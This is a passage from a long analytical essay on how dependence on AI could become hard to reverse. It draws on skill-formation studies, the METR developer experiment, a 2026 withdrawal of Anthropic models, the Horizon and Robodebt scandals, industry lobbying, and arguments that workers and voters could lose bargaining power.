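*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025, and looks for signs of AI use in their practice records. Ordinary users with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but this wasn't true of users who had qualified for elite competitions. People who were learning slowly anyway may have turned to AI more, so the records can't show whether AI use slowed their learning. The paper's explanation for the difference between the groups is that contests that forbid AI admit people who used it to learn and screen out those who used it to avoid practice. If that is right, employers could protect skills fairly cheaply by occasionally testing people without AI.

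Few employers would notice if AI were keeping beginners from becoming skilled unless someone measured it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the data now collected on AI use mostly record how people apply skills they already have. An AI company can count millions of conversations with skilled professionals without learning whether next year's beginners are becoming skilled. The paper raises the concern that the available data would be slow to reveal large-scale erosion of learning, though it does not claim that this is already happening.

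### Developers who won't work without AI

Dependence on AI can also make that dependence harder to measure. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment in which experienced software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. That August, it began a larger experiment with 57 developers, who listed tasks from their own projects and then learned which ones, chosen at random, they had to do without AI.

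METR (2026) reported in February that the results had become unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

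To see how this distorts the results, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours without AI. AI saves 1 hour on six of them and 8 hours on the other four.

> all ten tasks: 100 hours without AI, 62 hours with AI, so AI saves 38%
>
> only the six tasks submitted: 60 hours without AI, 54 hours with AI, so AI saves 10%

If the developer holds back the four tasks that would be most painful without AI, the experiment misses most of the benefit. METR thinks something like this happened. Developers from the original study who returned took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have slowed developers slightly.

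This is good evidence that many developers prefer not to work without AI, but only weak evidence that they can't. METR's developers had a median of ten years' experience, so most must have learned to program without AI, and the experiment did not test whether they still could. METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which it believes contributed to the refusals, so some who refused might have accepted the tedium of working without AI at the old rate.

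Developers' preferences still make dependence on AI harder to reverse, even if their skills are as good as ever. An employer who wanted developers to work without AI for a month would have to pay them more or risk losing them. These developers became reluctant to give up the tools before anyone had firm evidence that the tools saved them time.

For slow harms, the damage to the experiment may matter more than its result, because researchers who want to know what AI does to a profession need some people who work without it. METR has proposed workarounds, such as running shorter experiments with higher pay, or assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. These would cost more or create other problems. A researcher who waits ten years to study skill loss in programming may have better tools but no programmers working without AI to use as a comparison.

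### How quickly a workplace forgets

Organisational dependence has the least direct evidence. None of these studies followed a workplace that had dismissed the people who used to do the job. Some arithmetic at least shows why an office could become dependent long before its profession does.

Suppose a fifth of an office's staff leave each year, and their replacements learn to do the job only with AI. After five years, about a third of the staff (0.8⁵ = 0.33) can still do it without AI, and after ten years about a tenth can. If people stay in the profession for 40 years and a fortieth of them retire each year, three quarters of the profession still have the skill after ten years. The office could then recover by hiring from elsewhere, provided that other offices had kept their skilled staff. All these shares would be lower if people who once had the skill lost it, and the Polish study gives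 some reason to think they do.

If the benefits agency has to retrain its own workforce, the number of people who can teach limits how fast it can do so. Say it needs 300 caseworkers and can find ten who still know the work. Each can train five people a year, and a new caseworker needs two years on the job before training others.

| End of year | People able to train others that year | Newly trained | Total caseworkers |
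|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | 10 | 50 | 110 |
| 3 | 10 | 50 | 160 |
| 4 | 60 | 140 | 300 |

The agency could have finished in a year if it had started with 60 experienced caseworkers. Extra money would help mainly if it brought more of the old staff out of retirement.

AI might shorten the wait. If it let each experienced caseworker train 25 people a year, the agency would finish training in the second year. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that this could work if trainees asked the AI for explanations, and might fail if they let it decide the claims.

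### Two models withdrawn for 19 days

A US government order in June 2026 amounted to a rough test of technical dependence. Anthropic had released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Three days later, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026), the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no practical way to screen them all out, so it turned both models off for everyone.

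Some users had come to rely on the models. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that many allied governments were already using Mythos for cybersecurity. The ban also applied to foreign staff at American companies, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The government allowed a restricted return of Mythos 5 on June 26 and dropped the controls a few days later. Both models were back on July 1.

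*Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, by the software company Cosmic, suggests that many customers coped easily. Cosmic told its customers that any automated work it had rerouted to Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model that the order didn't affect, would stay there until they switched it back. Anyone who never did so would keep using the substitute after the reason for it had gone, which is a small and harmless example of hysteresis.

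The episode is weak evidence about whether dependence on AI is hard to reverse. The public had used Fable 5 for only three days, and a similar model from the same company was available throughout, so nobody had to go back to working without AI. A harder test would be to remove every comparable model from an organisation that had used them for years, but no government is likely to arrange that on purpose.

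Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) argued that the order was a warning to foreign customers not to build their future on American AI. Vaziri, Dekate and Sklavounakis of the consultancy Gartner advised companies to separate their most important work from any single model or provider, and to choose their own substitutes rather than accept the supplier's replacement. Companies have reason to follow this advice because withdrawals could happen again. Conner (2026), writing in Lawfare, describes the government's new powers over model releases as licensing in practice.

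Companies can see the threat of a sudden AI withdrawal and prepare for it. A chief executive is more likely to notice when a supplier disappears for 19 days than when three experienced caseworkers retire. Companies may respond by signing a contract with a second AI supplier, which protects them from the next export order but leaves their staff as dependent on AI as before.

### Chinese models in American companies

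A company can avoid this kind of withdrawal by using an open-weight model, which it downloads and runs on its own computers, so the developer can't switch it off remotely. Some of the best-known open-weight models are Chinese, and American companies use them. Airbnb's chief executive, for example, said in 2025 that the company relied on Alibaba's Qwen models.

Suppose the US government decided that Chinese models were a security risk and ordered American companies to remove them.

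Replacing a model could plausibly be slow. A company that has customised a model for its own data would have to repeat that work with another one and test the results. Some companies may also depend on a Chinese model without having chosen it, because a supplier built it into a product they bought, and they would have to find it before they could replace it.

A good estimate of how long it takes to replace an AI model would have to come from companies that had done it and recorded the time. The time probably varies a great deal. A start-up that uses a model to draft emails could replace it in an afternoon, while a hospital that had to get every change approved might need much longer, regardless of which country the model came from.

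If the companies replaced the Chinese models with American ones, they would be just as reliant on AI as before. The order might be sensible security policy, but it would not help a worker who can no longer do the job without a model.

### Using AI to replace old software

AI can also weaken technical lock-in by writing software. Companies often keep old programs for decades because rewriting them would take too long and cost too much. Suppose rewriting a program would take ten engineers two years and cost £2 million. If AI could do it in a month for £100,000, with one engineer supervising, the company would have less reason to keep the old program.

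Savings like these would undermine part of the argument for lock-in. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, a technology's lead grows partly because workers and equipment adapt to it. If AI can adapt software to a rival technology in a few weeks, an early lead matters less. A company that wants to leave an AI supplier could have another supplier's AI rewrite the code that connects the model to the company's other systems. This could also speed up the removal of a Chinese model.

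But software is unusually easy to replace, because engineers can check a rewrite by running the old and new programs on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. Nobody can check a new team of caseworkers that quickly. A faithful rewrite also preserves the original's mistakes. If the benefits agency had its system rewritten in a month and tested it against the old one, the new system would have to refuse the same people to pass, including those refused by mistake.

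Someone also has to maintain the new code. An engineer who supervised an AI while it wrote half a million lines may know that code less well than the people who wrote the old code by hand. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, participants with AI trailed the others most at finding errors. If the company uses AI to help with maintenance too, the rewrite has made it less dependent on an old programming language but more dependent on AI.

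A falling cost of changing suppliers could therefore mislead the people in charge. Suppose AI cuts the cost of replacing the agency's system from £10 million to £1 million, while the cost of rebuilding its workforce rises from £10 million to £80 million. An official who looks only at the software contract will conclude that the agency has more freedom every year. The official may even dismiss the last few caseworkers, because a second supplier seems to be enough of a backup.

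A choice of suppliers is still useful because it protects the agency against price rises and withdrawals, and it could end the wrongful refusals if they came from a fault in one company's model. Switching suppliers would not stop the refusals if every supplier trained its system on the agency's past decisions, since each new system could learn to refuse the same claimants.

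## Can institutions rebuilt around AI be changed once the harm is clear?

Suppose the auditor's findings from year 10 reach the legislature, and nobody disputes that the benefits agency has refused large numbers of valid claims. To stop these refusals, the legislature would still have to change statutes, budgets and contracts that people have built around the AI system, and some of those people would lose by the change.

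Britain and Australia have faced a similar problem with automated systems much cruder than today's AI. Courts ruled against the British system after it had been in use for 20 years, and against the Australian one after a little over four. In both cases, people inside the responsible organisations knew of serious problems long before the ruling.

### How politics entrenches a technology

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, applied Arthur's work on competing technologies to politics and concluded that a bad path is often harder to leave in government than in a market. A public agency rarely has a rival, and its rules bind even people who object to them. Mistakes are also harder to recognise, because politics has nothing like prices or profits to show how well an institution is doing.

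Once a law is in force, people learn the skills it requires and build organisations around it, which makes it harder to abandon. By year 10, lawyers and advice charities have learned to work with the benefits agency's rewritten rules. The treasury has long since spent the money saved on salaries on other things, so hiring caseworkers again looks like new spending, and a minister who proposes it has to name a tax to raise or a service to cut.

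The system's supplier has a strong interest in keeping it in use. Suppose the contract earns the supplier a profit of £30 million a year, and wrongful refusals cost 20,000 people £1,500 a year each, which also comes to £30 million. The supplier can easily justify spending £1 million on lobbyists. No claimant has more than £1,500 a year at stake, and many don't know they have lost anything. Those who do know would benefit from a change in the law whether or not they campaigned for it, so most have reason to leave the campaigning to others.

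Pierson adds that such an advantage can become less visible as it grows. People with authority can rewrite the rules in their own favour, and opponents who expect to lose stop fighting openly. An official who sees few appeals may conclude that claimants are satisfied when they have only given up.

Courts can also entrench a system. Suppose an appeal court approved the agency's method in year 3, and tribunals have since relied on that ruling to uphold 5,000 refusals. If a claimant challenges the method in year 10, a win would cast doubt on all 5,000, so the government's lawyers have a strong reason to fight that one case.

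Officials also have reputations to protect. The director who introduced the system may have won promotion for speeding up decisions and assured legislators for years that those decisions were accurate. Pierson argues that people in complicated political settings tend to absorb information that fits their beliefs and filter out the rest. The director may therefore sincerely regard the audit as a fluke.

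Even a minister who accepts the audit may prefer to leave the problem to a successor. Pierson recounts that David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, declined in 1981 to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010, when an adviser raised the long-term finances of Social Security. Suppose that rebuilding the agency's workforce takes two years and costs £80 million, and that it then prevents £15 million of wrongful refusals a year for 20 years:

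> over the whole period: (20 × £15 million) − £80 million = £220 million gained
>
> before an election in two years: £80 million spent, nothing gained

The minister would have to stay in office for more than seven years to see the project pay for itself (2 + 80 ÷ 15 = 7.3), and so would the next minister.

Liebowitz and Margolis expect investors to back an option that pays off only in the long run, for example by buying shares in a company that will make money in 15 years. Pierson's main reply is that investors can't back a better public institution, such as a benefits office, in this way because it has no shares to sell.

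Pierson's case is mostly theoretical, but the article cites political scientist Theda Skocpol's count of 58 American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population (or half that, for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that level for at least five decades. But an association can last because its members still like it, so survival alone is weak evidence of lock-in. In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) cautioned that the term "path dependence" was being applied to almost any process in which someone could "find or claim evidence of increasing returns".

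Governments, unlike markets, can also order everyone to switch at once. Pierson cites Britain's move to metric units, but notes that switching was fairly cheap and the main difficulty was getting everyone to do it together. The legislature could repeal the agency's rules in an afternoon, but it couldn't supply the several hundred trained caseworkers the agency would then need.

### The Post Office and Horizon

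Fujitsu supplied accounting software called Horizon to Britain's state-owned Post Office. When Horizon showed that money was missing from a branch, the Post Office held the branch's postmaster liable and often prosecuted them.

Some of the losses shown by the Post Office's Horizon software were false. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew the software could show false losses before its rollout began in about September 1999. Postmasters started complaining almost at once. Some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the first version could make such errors, yet the Post Office maintained that Horizon's data was always accurate.

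About 1,000 people across the United Kingdom were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon data, and thousands more lost money or their livelihoods. Families attribute 13 suicides to false shortfalls. The inquiry did not determine what caused those deaths but considered a connection a real possibility.

The law made the software hard to challenge, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Under a 1984 act, anyone who relied on a computer-produced document in court had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the contents. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing that requirement. From 2000, courts in England and Wales instead presumed that a computer had been working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The Post Office began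 prosecuting people using data from its Horizon software the same year.

A defendant could rebut the presumption by showing that the software might have been faulty, and the prosecution then had to prove that it wasn't. But a postmaster who saw only an unexplained shortfall on a screen had little chance of finding the fault that caused it. Fujitsu had written the software, and the Post Office denied that it was faulty.

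Some people therefore ignored what was known about Horizon, and others were never told. Some Fujitsu engineers would have learned little from a study of its reliability in 2003, but the study might have saved a defendant from prison if it had been independent and the court had seen it. Research could have helped only if someone outside the two organisations had been able to examine the software and publish the results.

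Postmasters had to organise to get that far. They formed a campaign group in 2009, and by 2016 about 555 claimants were ready to sue together. The High Court accepted their main arguments in 2019. The UK government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) reports that more than 13,300 claimants had received about £1,666 million by that date, and that the Post Office was still assessing 1,326 claims in the largest compensation scheme. Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reports that a parliamentary committee urged ministers to finish that scheme in 2026 and Fujitsu to make an interim payment immediately.

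An organisation can end a harmful practice years before it can stop using the technology behind it. The Post Office stopped prosecuting postmasters in England and Wales on data from its Horizon software in 2013, but its branches still use a version of that software. Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon software replacement contract* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Post Office had not yet signed part of the contract for a replacement.

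The legal presumption has outlasted the scandal too. The government asked for views on it in January 2025. Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that the Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti proposed abolishing it in March 2026. Under her amendment, courts could still have accepted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, but would have had to be satisfied that any other computer evidence was reliable. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the minister indicated a preference for changing court rules instead. One peer complained that this "leaves in place the absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable when it often isn't.

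The government has reason to be cautious, because many prosecutions for fraud, sexual offences and driving offences now rely on digital evidence, and a badly drafted rule could clog the courts. It has suggested limiting any reform to evidence generated by software, including AI, and excluding text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. Supporters of reform answered that France, Germany and India have stricter rules and that their criminal courts still function.

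### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for reclaiming welfare payments that the government believed it had overpaid. According to a summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission's report, it began as a pilot under a 2015 budget measure, and later budgets expanded it. Systems often become entrenched this way, because a government that has counted on the money must find it elsewhere if the scheme ends.

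The scheme estimated what people had earned while on benefits by spreading the income in their tax records evenly over time. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and honestly claimed benefits in the second half. Spreading that income over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden that amount each fortnight while on benefits. The hypothetical benefits agency's system also makes mistakes when earnings are irregular, though nobody there knows it.

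Estimates of the harm differ because they count different things. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Mortgage Business put the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people, not all of whom paid. The Prime Minister of Australia, whose government replaced the one responsible, referred to more than 500,000 victims in a statement titled *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

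The same statement accuses the earlier ministers of having "dismissed or ignored" concerns from victims, public servants and legal experts for almost five years. A political rival has a motive to make that accusation, but the royal commission also heard evidence that officials had ignored advice about whether the scheme was legal.

In 2017 the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints against the national government, published a report on the scheme that left out concerns about its legality. The royal commission found that this gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy", The Canberra Times reported. Officials can cite a weak review against later critics, which can make it worse than no review.

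The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in late 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020.

| | Horizon | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1999 | 2015 |
| Who knew of problems early | Some Fujitsu staff, then postmasters | Officials who received legal advice, and victims |
| Court ruling | 2019 | 2019 |
| Start to ruling | 20 years | About 4 years |
| People harmed | About 1,000 convicted; over 13,300 compensated so far | 381,000 paid money they did not owe |
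| The system afterwards | A version is still in use | Ended by 2020 |

Robodebt ended much sooner, probably in part because Australia could pay benefits without it. Its central fault also raised a question of law that one court could settle for everybody. Horizon's faults, by contrast, were intermittent, and the Post Office could treat each shortfall as one postmaster's dishonesty.

Research time was close to zero in both cases because somebody already had the essential facts. Almost all of the delay was enactment time. Researchers who arrived sooner or in greater numbers, but only wrote reports for the officials in charge, would probably have met the same resistance.

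That conclusion only partly applies to AI. Both cases became famous because officials behaved badly, so they are weak evidence of how often an agency listens to an early warning and quietly fixes a fault. Robodebt's method could be explained to a judge in a few minutes, whereas an AI system trained on past decisions might refuse the wrong people for reasons that nobody, including its supplier, has worked out. At the benefits agency, knowledge was indeed missing until year 10, but even if the research had come earlier, someone would still have had to make the agency act.

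### AI companies and the rules on AI

AI companies have recently become the kind of political force that Pierson describes. Leading the Future, a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The industry is not united, though, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports stronger rules on AI.

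Much of the dispute concerns state laws. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decision systems. Supporters argued that 50 sets of rules would burden small companies most and help China catch up. Critics, including state attorneys general from both parties, objected that Congress had no national rules to replace the state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

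A ten-year ban could last as long as it takes to discover a slow harm. If such a ban had begun when the benefits agency installed its system, it would have ended at about the time the auditor found the wrongful refusals. The companies' complaint about the cost of following 50 sets of rules is reasonable, but a single national rule would prevent researchers from comparing refusal rates between states with and without human caseworkers. If the national rule proved mistaken, only Congress could correct it.

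In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress in confidence. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already under consideration (The Next Web, October 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic's draft would have let evaluators test models without a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this provision was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

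There is a case for making the government prove its claims in court, since officials could otherwise block a model for political reasons. Anthropic had already withdrawn two models on government orders that June. But a slow harm would almost never meet a test of imminent catastrophe. A law like this could be a sensible response to sudden threats and still do nothing for the benefits agency's claimants.

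None of this amounts to lock-in so far. The Senate overwhelmingly rejected a proposal that had powerful industry backers, and donations aren't evidence of what legislators would have done without them. For slow harms, the greater worry is that the companies' influence may grow as more public services depend on their products.

### A late limit on social media

Australia's restrictions on social media are a more hopeful precedent. Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over in 2006. In November 2024, after years of public argument over whether social media harms children, the Australian parliament set a minimum age of 16 for accounts. The law took effect on 10 December 2025, when someone who had joined Facebook at 13 in 2006 was about 32.

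The law requires large platforms such as Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to keep younger children from having accounts. Platforms that fail to do so can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and their parents face no penalties. The government moved fast once it had made up its mind. Parliament passed the bill in about a week, and the platforms had a year to prepare.

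In January 2026 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, reported that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so many of them must have had several accounts, and the total doesn't measure how many children stopped using social media. Some children will have lied about their age or borrowed a parent's login. The law was meant to help children sleep better and feel happier, and the number of closed accounts doesn't measure that either.

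Still, a parliament overruled some of the world's richest companies on a product that most of its voters used every day, while researchers disagreed about how much social media harms the average child. Millions of voters had a personal reason to care because they could see their own children on their phones, but few voters have watched a benefits office turn down a valid claim.

The Australian law also didn't require anyone to rebuild an institution. Children who lost their accounts still had schools, phones and friends, and adults could carry on as before. But if a legislature switched off the benefits agency's AI system in year 10, nobody would be left to decide claims.

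## What if people lose the bargaining power they would need to demand a remedy?

Horizon and social media harmed people without taking away their means of correcting the harm. Horizon ruined many postmasters, but the people in charge still needed postmasters, and voters in general, as much as before. The postmasters could still organise, hire lawyers and sue, though it took them 20 years to win. Australian parents who wanted limits on social media could vote against a government that ignored them.

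AI could directly weaken people's ability to demand a remedy. People win concessions largely because somebody needs their work, taxes, votes or consent, and this bargaining power shrinks as AI supplies what they used to supply. Each year of delay would then lengthen the time needed to enact a remedy.

### From wages to votes

According to Kulveit and colleagues, people first lose bargaining power with their employers. A company that can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing has less reason to hire people or to fear a strike. This can begin before AI can do the job. Companies stop training people for work they expect to automate, and young people stop studying for it. That leaves fewer skilled people to hire, which gives companies another reason to buy the AI.

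As wages shrink relative to other income, households buy a smaller share of what companies sell, and their preferences have less influence on what companies make. This loss of influence might not show up in the usual statistics, because the economy may still be growing quickly and most people may be richer than before.

Governments would then need their citizens less, because they would depend less on taxes from wages. They now also rely on soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated surveillance and weapons to weaken that check.

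Some invented figures show how a demand can fail without anyone repealing a right. A government collects £100 billion a year, and workers threaten a strike that would cut the year's wages by a tenth unless it pays for a remedy costing £4 billion:

> if £60 billion comes from taxes on wages: the strike costs the government £6 billion, so the remedy is cheaper
>
> if £15 billion comes from taxes on wages: the strike costs the government £1.5 billion, so refusing is cheaper

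The calculation leaves out elections, and a person's vote has the same legal force after they lose their job. Kulveit and colleagues think elections would continue but have less influence on government, because politicians would rely on AI to draft laws and officials would rely on it to apply them, until few citizens could follow what the government was doing. This part of the argument is less certain than the part about strikes.

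Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI with oil. Some countries with great mineral wealth neglect their people because their income doesn't depend on an educated population. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to lose the incentive to invest in people in the same way, which they call the intelligence curse. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

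Drago and Laine dispute the common claim that some jobs, such as teaching, are safe because people will always want a human to do them. Parents may well want human teachers, they argue, but parents without wages couldn't pay them, and the state would no longer have a financial reason to.

### Remedies that depend on one another

People who hear this argument usually propose remedies, most of which depend on some other institution continuing to work well. Kulveit compares this habit to a shell game in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. The table applies the comparison to six common proposals.

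| Remedy | What it relies on | How AI could weaken that |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | Employers who need the workers | AI does the work |
| Boycotts | Households' share of spending | Wages are a smaller part of income |
| Payments to everyone from a tax on AI | A government that answers to voters | The government needs AI companies' taxes more than voters' |
| Living on shares | Courts that protect small owners | Small owners have less influence over the state |
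| Elections | Voters who can judge what officials do | AI writes and applies much of the law |
| Mass protest | Police and soldiers who might refuse orders | Machines do more of the policing |

Universal payments are the clearest example of this difficulty. They would solve the immediate problem of income, and a government might well introduce them. But citizens would then depend on the government's generosity, instead of the government depending on their taxes and therefore needing their cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the state would gain economic power over the people it was helping.

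The remedies might still work. Several partly weakened institutions may hold each other up for a long time. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson asks why the economy, the state and culture wouldn't keep one another good, since they start out that way. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the links between them can carry harmful influence as well as good. The tobacco industry, for example, used its profits for decades to shape both laws and public attitudes. Decline is therefore possible, but showing that it is likely would take evidence from places where rulers stopped needing their people's money, or where they feared their people's anger.

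### What oil has done to democracy

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. Ross found some support for three explanations: oil money lets rulers keep taxes low and buy support, it pays for security forces, and it makes a country richer without the education and skilled jobs that have helped people elsewhere to organise.

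Comparisons between countries can mislead, because many oil states might have been dictatorships even without oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo instead followed countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalyzed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil did hinder moves to democracy from about 1980, after governments had taken control of their oil industries. Before governments took control, foreign companies had kept much of the profit.

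If Andersen and Ross are right, the source of a country's wealth matters less than who receives it. Private companies collect most of the income from AI, so a government would resemble an oil state only if it taxed or owned a large part of that income. If it didn't, the companies would hold the power that oil gives rulers, and research on oil offers little evidence about that case.

Oil-rich autocracies also differ widely in how well their people fare. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, in *From Rents to Welfare* (2023), compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned a little over $8,000 per person per year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers spend on welfare when they fear revolt,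 and Oman's sultan had come to power during a rebellion. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect anyone from the intelligence curse, since a ruler can withdraw welfare later and might use AI to detect a revolt before it started.

Established democracies have done better. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it now has a public fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. That is encouraging for the rich democracies where much of the AI industry is based. But Norway's government still needed Norwegians to work as teachers, nurses and police officers, and to run the oil industry. No oil state has been able to do without human labour, so even the worst of them is only a mild case of what Kulveit and colleagues describe.

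### Votes won by the threat of unrest

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argue that nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote to prevent revolution. Offering them money instead would not have worked, they argue, because nobody would have believed a promise to keep paying once the danger had passed.

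Suppose a revolt would be worth £30 million to the workers, after subtracting the damage it would cause. The elite can pay them £8 million a year but will do so only while it feels threatened. If the threat will last ten years, the workers can count on £80 million and have no need to revolt. If it will fade within a year, they can count on only £8 million. The elite then has to offer something that will outlast the threat. The vote does this because it lets the workers set taxes themselves after the threat has faded.

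There is some evidence that unrest helped extend the vote. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck, 2015) studies the riots of 1830 and 1831, in which English farm labourers smashed threshing machines. Places close to the riots elected more supporters of reform in 1831, and Parliament widened the vote the next year, though most of the labourers had to wait until 1884 to get it. *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico, 2004) offers a different explanation, in which part of the elite wants more voters so that politicians will compete by providing public services, such as sanitation, instead of favours for a few.

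Acemoglu and Robinson's theory implies that if AI made revolt hopeless, rulers would have no reason to offer votes or money to people who don't yet have the vote. The theory is more hopeful for citizens of democracies, because the vote was valuable only if it could outlast the threat of revolt that won it. People in many countries have kept the vote for generations without a serious prospect of revolution.

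But anyone who tried to abolish elections during those generations would have faced strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who might change sides. Nobody can tell from the historical record how long the vote would last if all those deterrents weakened at once.

### Jobs that nobody gets

If people were already losing bargaining power with their employers, the loss should show first in hiring and pay. Drago and Laine predict that companies will begin by freezing entry-level hiring and later lay off people in more senior roles.

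American data are consistent with the beginning of that sequence. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, that the United States has 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The two groups say that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

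A gradual cut in hiring is much harder to notice than a wave of layoffs. Someone who loses a job knows the date and the employer, and has colleagues in the same position. Large American companies usually have to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, but no law makes them announce the jobs they have decided not to fill. If a tenth of a company's 1,000 employees leave each year and it replaces half of them, it will have about 774 after five years without having dismissed anyone. A union would struggle to call a strike on behalf of the people who would have been hired, because they never joined the company.

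The unemployment rate can miss them too, because it counts only people who are looking for work. In a workforce of 100 with five people looking, the rate is 5%. If one of the five gives up, it falls to about 4%, even though nobody has found a job. This is partly why the American rate fell to 4.0% in November 2026, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, and the workforce shrank by about 178,000 people, bringing the decline over the year to a million.

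People leave the workforce for many reasons, such as retirement. The economist Carl Weinberg read the same figures as a sign of full employment, with few idle people left to hire. Workers normally gain bargaining power when they are scarce. But hourly pay had risen only 3% in a year, while prices had risen 3.7%.

AI is only one possible cause of the missing white-collar jobs. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This is some evidence that AI is the cause, but it is weaker because the industries that use AI most were also among those that hired heavily during the pandemic. The estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs also assumes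 that the old rate of growth would have continued.

Labour's share of income was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, its lowest level, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). The records go back to 1947, and the share was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A New Low for American Workers* (2026). On a different measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of all American income in the third quarter of 2026, and 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

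AI can't explain most of this decline, because ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis found that by then the share had already fallen to its lowest level since the Great Depression (quoted in Jayakumar, 2026, *The Record Divide Between Corporate Profits and Worker Pay*). Haver Analytics, which adjusts the figures for some taxes, estimates that the share fell by eight percentage points between 2000 and 2022. With data through early 2026, it says of a further fall caused by AI that "it hasn't happened yet".

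The figures show that workers' share of income can fall for two decades without producing a political response strong enough to reverse it, though they don't show that AI has weakened American workers. A further decline caused by AI could look like a continuation of the earlier one for several years.

### Could people live on capital instead?

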